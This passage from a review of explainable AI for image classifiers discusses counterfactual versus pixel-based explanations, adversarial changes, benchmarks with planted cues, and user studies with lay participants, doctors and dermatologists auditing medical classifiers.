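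In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a further check. They add noise to each edited image and remove it again, several times, and accept the edit only if the new answer stays the same every time. Like the filter in ACE, this should eliminate most faint patterns.

*A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) uses a pixel test to check a factor test. It redraws retinal images with more twisted blood vessels. In three examples, the strongest change raised the predicted probability of diabetic retinopathy from below 0.17 to above 0.93, and two different classifiers responded this way. Grad-CAM maps highlighted the twisted vessels, which the paper takes as evidence that the classifiers were responding to vessel shape rather than to flaws in the redrawing. The maps rule out flaws at the edge of the picture,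 but the program redrew the vessels themselves, so the highlighted areas could also contain flaws.

A tester can also undo the edit piece by piece, keeping only the changes needed to flip the classification. This applies Halpern's minimality condition to the edit. If a program had added a tumour and also brightened the rest of the scan, this method would separate the effects of those two changes, but not the effects of the tumour's shape and brightness.

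### Are adversarial changes explanations?

A simple classifier shows why the small changes in an adversarial example, often invisible to people, can be enough to flip an answer. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. The numbers run from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Moving every number by 1/255, a single level of brightness, in whichever direction raises the total adds

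150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

Turning one black pixel white changes three numbers and typically adds at most 0.03. The invisible change therefore has as much effect as turning about 200 black pixels white.

By the usual definition, this change is a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which made such explanations popular, describes an adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name", because both are the smallest change to the input that alters the answer. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) also find the two formally equivalent, and argue that they differ only in what the change means. According to *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben treats adversarial examples as a subclass of counterfactual explanations.

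The best argument for accepting them as explanations is that the classifier does respond to the pattern. A test that permits only changes people find meaningful assumes that the classifier processes images as people do. In the simple classifier above, each number moves in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so the invisible pattern accurately describes which changes raise the classifier's score. Jeanneret and colleagues note that attacks on *robust* classifiers, which developers train to resist small changes, produce visible and meaningful edits. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) makes the same point. So when the same kind of attack on an ordinary classifier produces noise, the fault may lie in the classifier rather than the test.

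By contrast, *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) requires a counterfactual explanation to be a change that is both as small as possible and meaningful to people. One practical reason for this is that ordinary networks can be fooled on a great many images whether or not they rely on a shortcut, so finding another adversarial change barely helps an auditor tell a sound classifier from a faulty one. The adversarial pattern may also play no part in how the classifier labels unaltered images, just as black squares play no part in recognising flatworms.

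Halpern's definition of an actual cause doesn't resolve the dispute, because it depends on which pixels change, not how much they change. In the simple classifier, a faint change to the whole image isn't an actual cause if repainting a smaller set of 200 pixels would also flip the answer. An attack that drastically alters a few scattered pixels could be an actual cause, although a person would learn no more from it than from the faint change.

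An adversarial change is good evidence that a classifier is fragile, but poor evidence of what it normally relies on. Trying the change on a second network helps to identify patterns that exploit the first network's particular weights. This test isn't decisive, because a meaningless edit can sometimes fool both networks, and a hospital that uses only the first network may still need to know about changes that fool it alone.

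The patches made by Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues fall between these cases. They are confined to one region, so a person can at least see where the change is, but the researchers deliberately accept changes that don't resemble disease. The researchers measured flips and distances but didn't measure whether a patch would also work on a second classifier.

### Pixels and factors for the same digit classifier

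Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, computed both pixel and factor explanations for one classifier, a small convolutional network that recognises the ten digits. They used Morpho-MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with controllable stroke thickness, brightness and slant. In their causal graph, thicker strokes are also brighter.

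They trained two generative models, a VAE and a GAN with an encoder. Given an image x with attributes a, the encoder E recovers the writing style, and the generator G redraws the digit in that style with new attributes a′:

x′ = G(E(x, a), a′)

They then computed pixel maps for a series of such images. As the strokes of a 4 became thicker, regions that had counted towards "4" began to count towards "9", and vice versa. Tilting a 6 strongly clockwise made the network confuse it with 0, 2 and 8, while tilting it the other way made the network confuse it with 4, 5 and 8. A pixel map of the original digit wouldn't have revealed these effects, and a factor score alone wouldn't have shown which strokes were involved.

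For a factor score, they averaged the classifier's output over random writing styles z,

f̂(a) = E[f(G(z, a))],

and divided the credit among the attributes with Shapley values. Slant and thickness had the most influence, and brightness had less. The VAE and the GAN mostly agreed on the order of the attributes but not on the size of their effects, so the choice of generative model did affect the measurement. The averages used only four random styles, so some of the difference may be noise.

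In one example, the two kinds of test gave different results for brightness. Changing a digit's brightness didn't alter the classifier's scores, but a search for the pixels needed to keep the classifier's answer found that dimmer versions needed more of them. Brightness therefore affected how much of the digit could be removed without changing the answer. Testing only the scores of whole digits would have suggested that brightness was irrelevant.

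Taylor-Melanson and colleagues also compared their counterfactual images with those from OmniXAI, an open-source toolkit that edits pixels directly. One of their measures, IM1, uses two autoencoders, AE_q trained only on the target digit and AE_p trained only on the original one:

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_q(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − AE_p(x′)‖²

A value below 1 means the new image looks more like the target digit. The best generative versions scored 0.65, and OmniXAI's two methods scored 1.54 and 2.89. Separately trained classifiers also agreed with the original classifier most often on images from the best generative versions.

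IM1 measures resemblance to the target class, so it favours a method that generates members of that class. The generative search in this comparison also varied only the digit label, by blending the code for one digit with the code for another. The result shows that the classifier outputs "2" once a 1 has been changed to look enough like a 2. This is a reasonable check, but it doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the curve at the top of the 2 or the line at the bottom.

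### Benchmarks with planted cues

Testers who plant a cue in the data know the right answer in advance. Hasić and colleagues trained classifiers that take an image and a text as input. In one dataset, a 3×3-pixel marker in the corner of a handwritten digit image indicated the class "0". In another, chest X-rays labelled abnormal sometimes carried a hospital marker. The researchers kept only the test images on which the classifier followed the marker despite contrary evidence.

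Their method, CMA, uses diffusion models to edit the image and text until the answer changes. They scored its image edits, and the regions highlighted by other methods, by how much they overlapped with the marker. The score is the shared area divided by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Digits | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| MultiViz | 0.56 | 0.15 |
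| KernelSHAP | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAGLE | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Input × gradient | 0.00 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by perturbing the input, and EAGLE, much like ReX, searches for regions that are sufficient and necessary for the answer. A method can find the marker and still score low. For example, a region that contains the whole marker but is nine times as large scores 0.11, the same as EAGLE's result on the digits, but could still lead an auditor to the correct corner.

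CMA's success also doesn't clearly show that changing factors works better than changing pixels. For local edits, CMA tries different windows in the image, and the diffusion model redraws only what is inside each window. Like OCCAM, this is closer to masking a region and filling it in realistically than to changing a property. Searching through windows also suits a small, compact marker.

Hasić and colleagues also tested whether the methods could use an unusual balance between image and text to detect that the classifier had used a shortcut. CMA reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays. InterSHAP, which generates no edited images, did about as well, with 0.985 and 1.000. Each group in this test had at most 15 digits or 10 X-rays, so small differences mean little.

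Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods by how well they repaired image classifiers. In four of their five datasets, they made a cue, such as a watermark, correlate strongly with the class. Each of these four datasets had only 800 training images, about eight of which had the rarest combination of class and cue.

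Some repair methods need to know which images contain the cue. To identify these images without human labels, the researchers used SpRAy, which groups saliency maps and had revealed the source tag on the horse photographs. SpRAy struggled when the cue was complex or one combination was very rare. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) produced the most consistent repairs. In CFKD, a teacher selects edited images for retraining, as in the tests of DiDAE. Here SCE generated the images.

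This favours the generative approach, but the test isn't neutral. CFKD's teacher was an unbiased classifier instead of a human expert, so CFKD received reliable information about the true class of every edited image. Bender also helped invent both CFKD and SCE. Accuracy after retraining depends on the teacher and the retraining as well as on the explanations.

Unlike saliency maps, CFKD can help even when the training data contain no exceptions to a misleading correlation. If every smiling face in the data has a watermark and no other face does, SpRAy has no exceptions to find, but a generative model can try to draw a smiling face without a watermark. Delzer and Bender cite an earlier experiment in which CFKD reduced a classifier's bias under these conditions. CFKD can do this only if the generative model manages to draw a combination that the data don't contain.

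## Studies with lay users and clinicians

In Delzer and Bender's comparison, an unbiased classifier acted as the teacher, so no person had to understand the explanations. Other researchers have tested explanations on lay people, students and doctors, and the results depend heavily on the task. People need some understanding of a classifier to predict its answers or find out what it relies on, but they may not need any to diagnose a patient with its help, name a highlighted object or rate an explanation.

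### Diagnosis with and without explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin disease. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from a classifier that labeled ten of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only the classifier's answer and confidence. Others also got a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar pictures with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

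Average accuracy was 69.7% without help and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| Help | All images | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Participants with explanations gained more when the classifier was right and lost more when it was wrong. The loss was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain in every row. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the classifier more often without helping them notice its mistakes. The heatmap made little difference in either case.

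GPT-4V's explanations could be persuasive even when they were wrong. In one case the classifier mistook a mole for melanoma, and the explanation supported the mistake with the false claim that the two halves of the mole didn't match. When the classifier was right, the written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor showed the clearest advantage over heatmaps.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors typed their own diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases without the model's help and in about 33% with it. Seeing only the model's answer and confidence helped most, though not significantly more than the other kinds of help, and the written explanation helped least. But only the doctors who saw heatmaps or written explanations became significantly more confident.

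Wrong answers from the classifier hardly affected the doctors' accuracy. Their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not fall much, but expertise probably helped too. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the classifier more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

This study didn't measure how well anyone understood the classifier, and it didn't include generated counterfactual images.

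### Prediction, recognition and ratings

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which 1,150 online participants studied five example images and then predicted a classifier's outputs for seven new ones. One group saw the examples with explanations, another saw them without explanations, and a third saw them with heatmaps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the classifier. The third group predicted the outputs less well than the group without explanations.

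Several other recent studies set tasks that people could do well without learning anything about the classifier. In *SketchXplain* (2026), 176 participants tried to recognise facial expressions from sketches and other visual explanations shown for at most a sixth of a second. The paper distinguishes this task from predicting the AI's answer. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants judged whether they could recognise highlighted concepts and described them in their own words.

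*MorphoSHAP* (2026) used heatmaps to decide which parts of a photograph to leave visible, and asked 43 participants to name the object. This tests whether those parts are enough for a person to recognise the object, which can differ from what is enough for the classifier. Highlighting the piece of a tennis player's shorts that was enough for a ResNet50 to answer "racket" would correctly describe the network's behaviour, but people shown only that piece would presumably struggle to name the racket.

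In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether saliency maps gave enough information to understand a decision, and whether they trusted the classification. These questions have no right answers, so the ratings can't show whether a convincing map is wrong. *DEXTER* (2025) comes closer to a test with a known answer. It trained a classifier with and without gender bias and asked 100 crowd workers to rate how well the written reports reflected whether the bias was present.

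### Recognising what StylEx changes

The user study of StylEx in *Explaining in Style* also tested recognition. Participants saw two animations of one style coordinate changing, then picked out another animation of the same coordinate from a pair, so guessing would have been right half the time. The comparison method selected coordinates of a standard GAN by their correlation with the class.

| Classifier | StylEx, % correct | Correlation method, % correct |
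|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 98.3 | 85.0 |
| Perceived gender | 96.0 | 78.3 |
| Cat or dog | 93.3 | 65.0 |
| Sick or healthy leaf | 91.6 | 91.0 |

A second group used one to four words to describe what they saw changing. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the leading coordinate of the age classifier. All but one of the StylEx coordinates in this part of the study had a word that every participant used.

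These results show that people can tell the coordinates apart and mostly agree on names for them, but not that people could predict the classifier's answers. In the leaf results, for example, people recognised the correlation method's coordinates 91% of the time, although changing those coordinates rarely flipped the classifier's answer.

### Finding planted biases

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, consider such recognition tasks too simple to measure what people have learned about a classifier. Predicting the classifier's answers is harder, and they cite one earlier study that used this task for counterfactual images, *GANterfactual* by Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022). Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues asked their own participants to find out which properties a classifier relied on.

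Researchers invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. In the training images, colour and block shape were also correlated with the kind of animal, but background and posture were not. Because a program drew the images, the researchers could change one property at a time and measure its actual effect on the classifier. The classifier's answer flipped for 41.7% of images when they changed the leg position, 7.1% when they changed the colour and 3.9% when they changed the block shape.

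The main study had 240 participants, all with academic degrees. Each saw one of three displays:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 images, sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured Peeky or Stretchy.
- The counterfactual display had rows in which an animal gradually changed as the classifier's score moved from one class towards the other.
- The concept display highlighted regions of images that matched patterns found automatically inside the network.

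Participants then marked each of five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people who remained after the researchers removed careless or confused responses.

| Property | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
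| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Overall | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, the counterfactuals did not do significantly better than a simple grid of sorted images, although they did help people identify leg position and colour. Colour was hard to spot in the grid because the correlation was imperfect. Many participants expected every image to fit a rule, and most of them missed the colour bias after seeing, for example, both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies.

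The counterfactuals misled some participants about the background. Moving the classifier's internal features towards the other class also slightly changed the background. This change came from the classifier itself rather than a separate generative model, because the classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its own features back into an image. In their written answers, 21 participants mentioned the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant.

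The participants' mistake depends partly on how relevance is defined. Changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's answers, not far below the 3.9% for shape, so a participant who called the background relevant wasn't entirely wrong. Sixt and colleagues treated it as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction.

Participants shown the concept display scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, and often couldn't tell whether a highlighted animal meant that its colour, shape or posture mattered. The researchers had designed the images to be hard for methods that highlight regions, since colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A small marker in the corner of an X-ray would be much easier for such methods to highlight. The study also didn't include ordinary saliency maps.

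In the pilot studies, people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased, which is a reason for caution when measuring trust.

### Judging whether the classifier is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Most also saw one of four explanations:

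- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the region of a given size that gives the highest confidence when the rest is masked
- a heatmap from a program that finds the main object in a picture and doesn't use the classifier at all
- the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class.

| Explanation | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
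|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Main-object heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the training pictures helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM or the main-object heatmap did. The three heatmaps didn't differ significantly, although the main-object heatmap contained no information about the classifier. Any help people got from heatmaps may therefore have come from seeing where the object was.

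On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the training pictures than with no explanation. Extremal Perturbation is the method here most like a search for a sufficient pixel set. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often mark much of the dog's body without identifying the feature that distinguishes one breed from another. Explanations of any kind tended to make people accept wrong labels caused by adversarial changes.

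The mix of images makes these scores hard to apply to normal use. A third were ordinary images the network had labelled correctly, a third were ordinary images it had mislabelled, and a third were adversarial. Someone who rejected every label would have got about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered images in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and those shown heatmaps did better, reaching up to 88.8%. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people shown heatmaps did worse. People shown similar training pictures had the best result on dogs, 82.9%, although these pictures had hurt performance on the harder mix.

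In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, the six who saw training pictures also did better than the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, averaging 76.7% against 68.0%.

Automatic scores didn't predict which heatmaps would help. Nguyen and colleagues tested three common scores that compare a heatmap with a box a person drew around the object, and the highest correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22. The closeness score for counterfactual explanations may have a similar problem. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd workers preferred the explanation chosen by closeness in only 64% of cases. But those explanations concerned credit applications, and people may prefer an explanation that teaches them less about the classifier.

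### Dermatologists audit five classifiers

Specialists can check generated images for medical signs that lay people wouldn't recognise, but some studies ask them only whether the images look real. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish retinal images made by a diffusion model from real ones. This tests how realistic the images are, not what they show about the classifier. The pixel-based method in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* has not been tested with clinicians.

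In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used specialists to investigate the classifiers themselves. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). The audit covered five classifiers that can be used to tell melanoma from harmless look-alikes, including two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. For each classifier, the researchers trained one generative model on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for skin) and another on ordinary clinical photographs.

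Each generative model redrew an image twice, once to be classified as benign and once as malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, so changes that the model made to every image would largely cancel out. The researchers had also modified the training to discourage changes that didn't affect the classifier's output. They discarded pairs that weren't classified as intended or had visible artefacts.

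Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of images in random order, without knowing which version the classifier called malignant. They said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

Many of the differences made medical sense. The most common was a darker lesion, which the classifiers usually associated with malignancy, as dermatologists do. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, several colours in one lesion or a blue-white veil, all of which doctors use as signs of melanoma.

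The images also differed in the surrounding skin, including hair, texture, brown spots and a pink tint. Hair was usually associated with "benign" in the dermatoscope images, but could be associated with "malignant" in clinical photographs. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of pairs. The classifier's use of pinkness is probably a flaw learned from the data, since lighting and camera settings can make an image pinker. A saliency map would probably not reveal such a tint.

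DeGrave and colleagues checked the pink tint without a generative model. They used a formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images got more benign scores from the DeepDerm classifier and more malignant scores from Scanoma, as they had in the generated pairs. The largest change in any classifier's average output was 0.17. This is strong evidence that the tint matters, but the tint is only one of the attributes. Most of the other findings still need a separate test, because the researchers had no reliable way to change an attribute such as the pigment network without changing anything else.

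Some differences between the generated images were also hard to interpret. Darker surrounding skin was associated with "malignant" predictions, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. The change could represent skin tone, lighting or both, because the generative models may not separate them. The number of pairs in which an attribute appeared also doesn't directly measure its influence, because that number also depends on how often the attribute is relevant, what the generative model tends to change and how easily a dermatologist notices it.

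The dermatologists agreed most often with Scanoma about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. A doctor who picked the classifier whose explanations made the most sense could therefore have picked a less accurate one.

### An expert panel examines eight tasks

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight tasks using photographs of the outside of the eye and the retina, and chest X-rays. Doctors already do some of these tasks, such as detecting cataracts, but are not trained to do others, such as identifying smokers from their retinas.

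For each classifier, a program searched for style coordinates that often changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15, and kept about ten. One expert in each field then selected the clearest and most realistic of these for a panel of engineers, social scientists and medical specialists. One criterion was whether a change looked physiologically plausible. This could remove shortcuts that an audit should find, such as a source tag or a skin marking, because they would fail that criterion.

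The panel watched animations of each attribute changing, along with the classifier's predictions. The table gives some of its interpretations.

| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
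| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter vessels on the eye | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | More eyeliner | Probably a link through sex and age |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Possibly bedside X-rays of sicker patients |
| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possible new sign, linked to gland disease |

Finding the known signs was a check on the method. To check for confounding, Lang and colleagues trained most of the classifiers to predict sex and age as well as the main condition. Adding eyeliner raised the predicted probabilities that the person was female and had low haemoglobin, which is common in women of reproductive age. This supports the panel's interpretation, but photographing the same people with and without eyeliner would be a better test.

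The exposure finding also needs further testing, because the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The results section links "abnormal" to overexposed, darker X-rays, while the abstract links it to underexposure. An easy way to settle this would be to brighten and darken real X-rays with a formula, much as DeGrave and colleagues tested the pink tint.

The panel could sometimes check an explanation against the dataset. One X-ray classifier predicted patients' race, and was less likely to predict "Black" when the collarbones appeared higher. Collarbones tend to look higher in bedside X-rays. The panel had expected these to be more common among Black patients because of higher hospitalisation rates, but in this dataset they made up 69% of Black patients' X-rays and 76% of White patients'. The classifier may therefore have learned from how the hospital took the X-rays, though the panel couldn't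 fully explain the result.

A plausible medical story is weak evidence by itself. Before being told the direction of the effect, the medical experts expected a pale ring around the cornea to go with high blood sugar, because the ring becomes more common with age. The effect was the opposite. Researchers who knew the dataset then suggested that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were healthier. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age supported this explanation, but the experts had been able to explain the effect in either direction.

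Lang and colleagues state that their method doesn't establish causality. This caveat applies more to claims about patients than to claims about the classifiers, whose outputs did change when the researchers moved each coordinate. But the visible change in the image may not be the one that affected the output, and for some coordinates the experts could see that the image was changing but couldn't clearly describe how.
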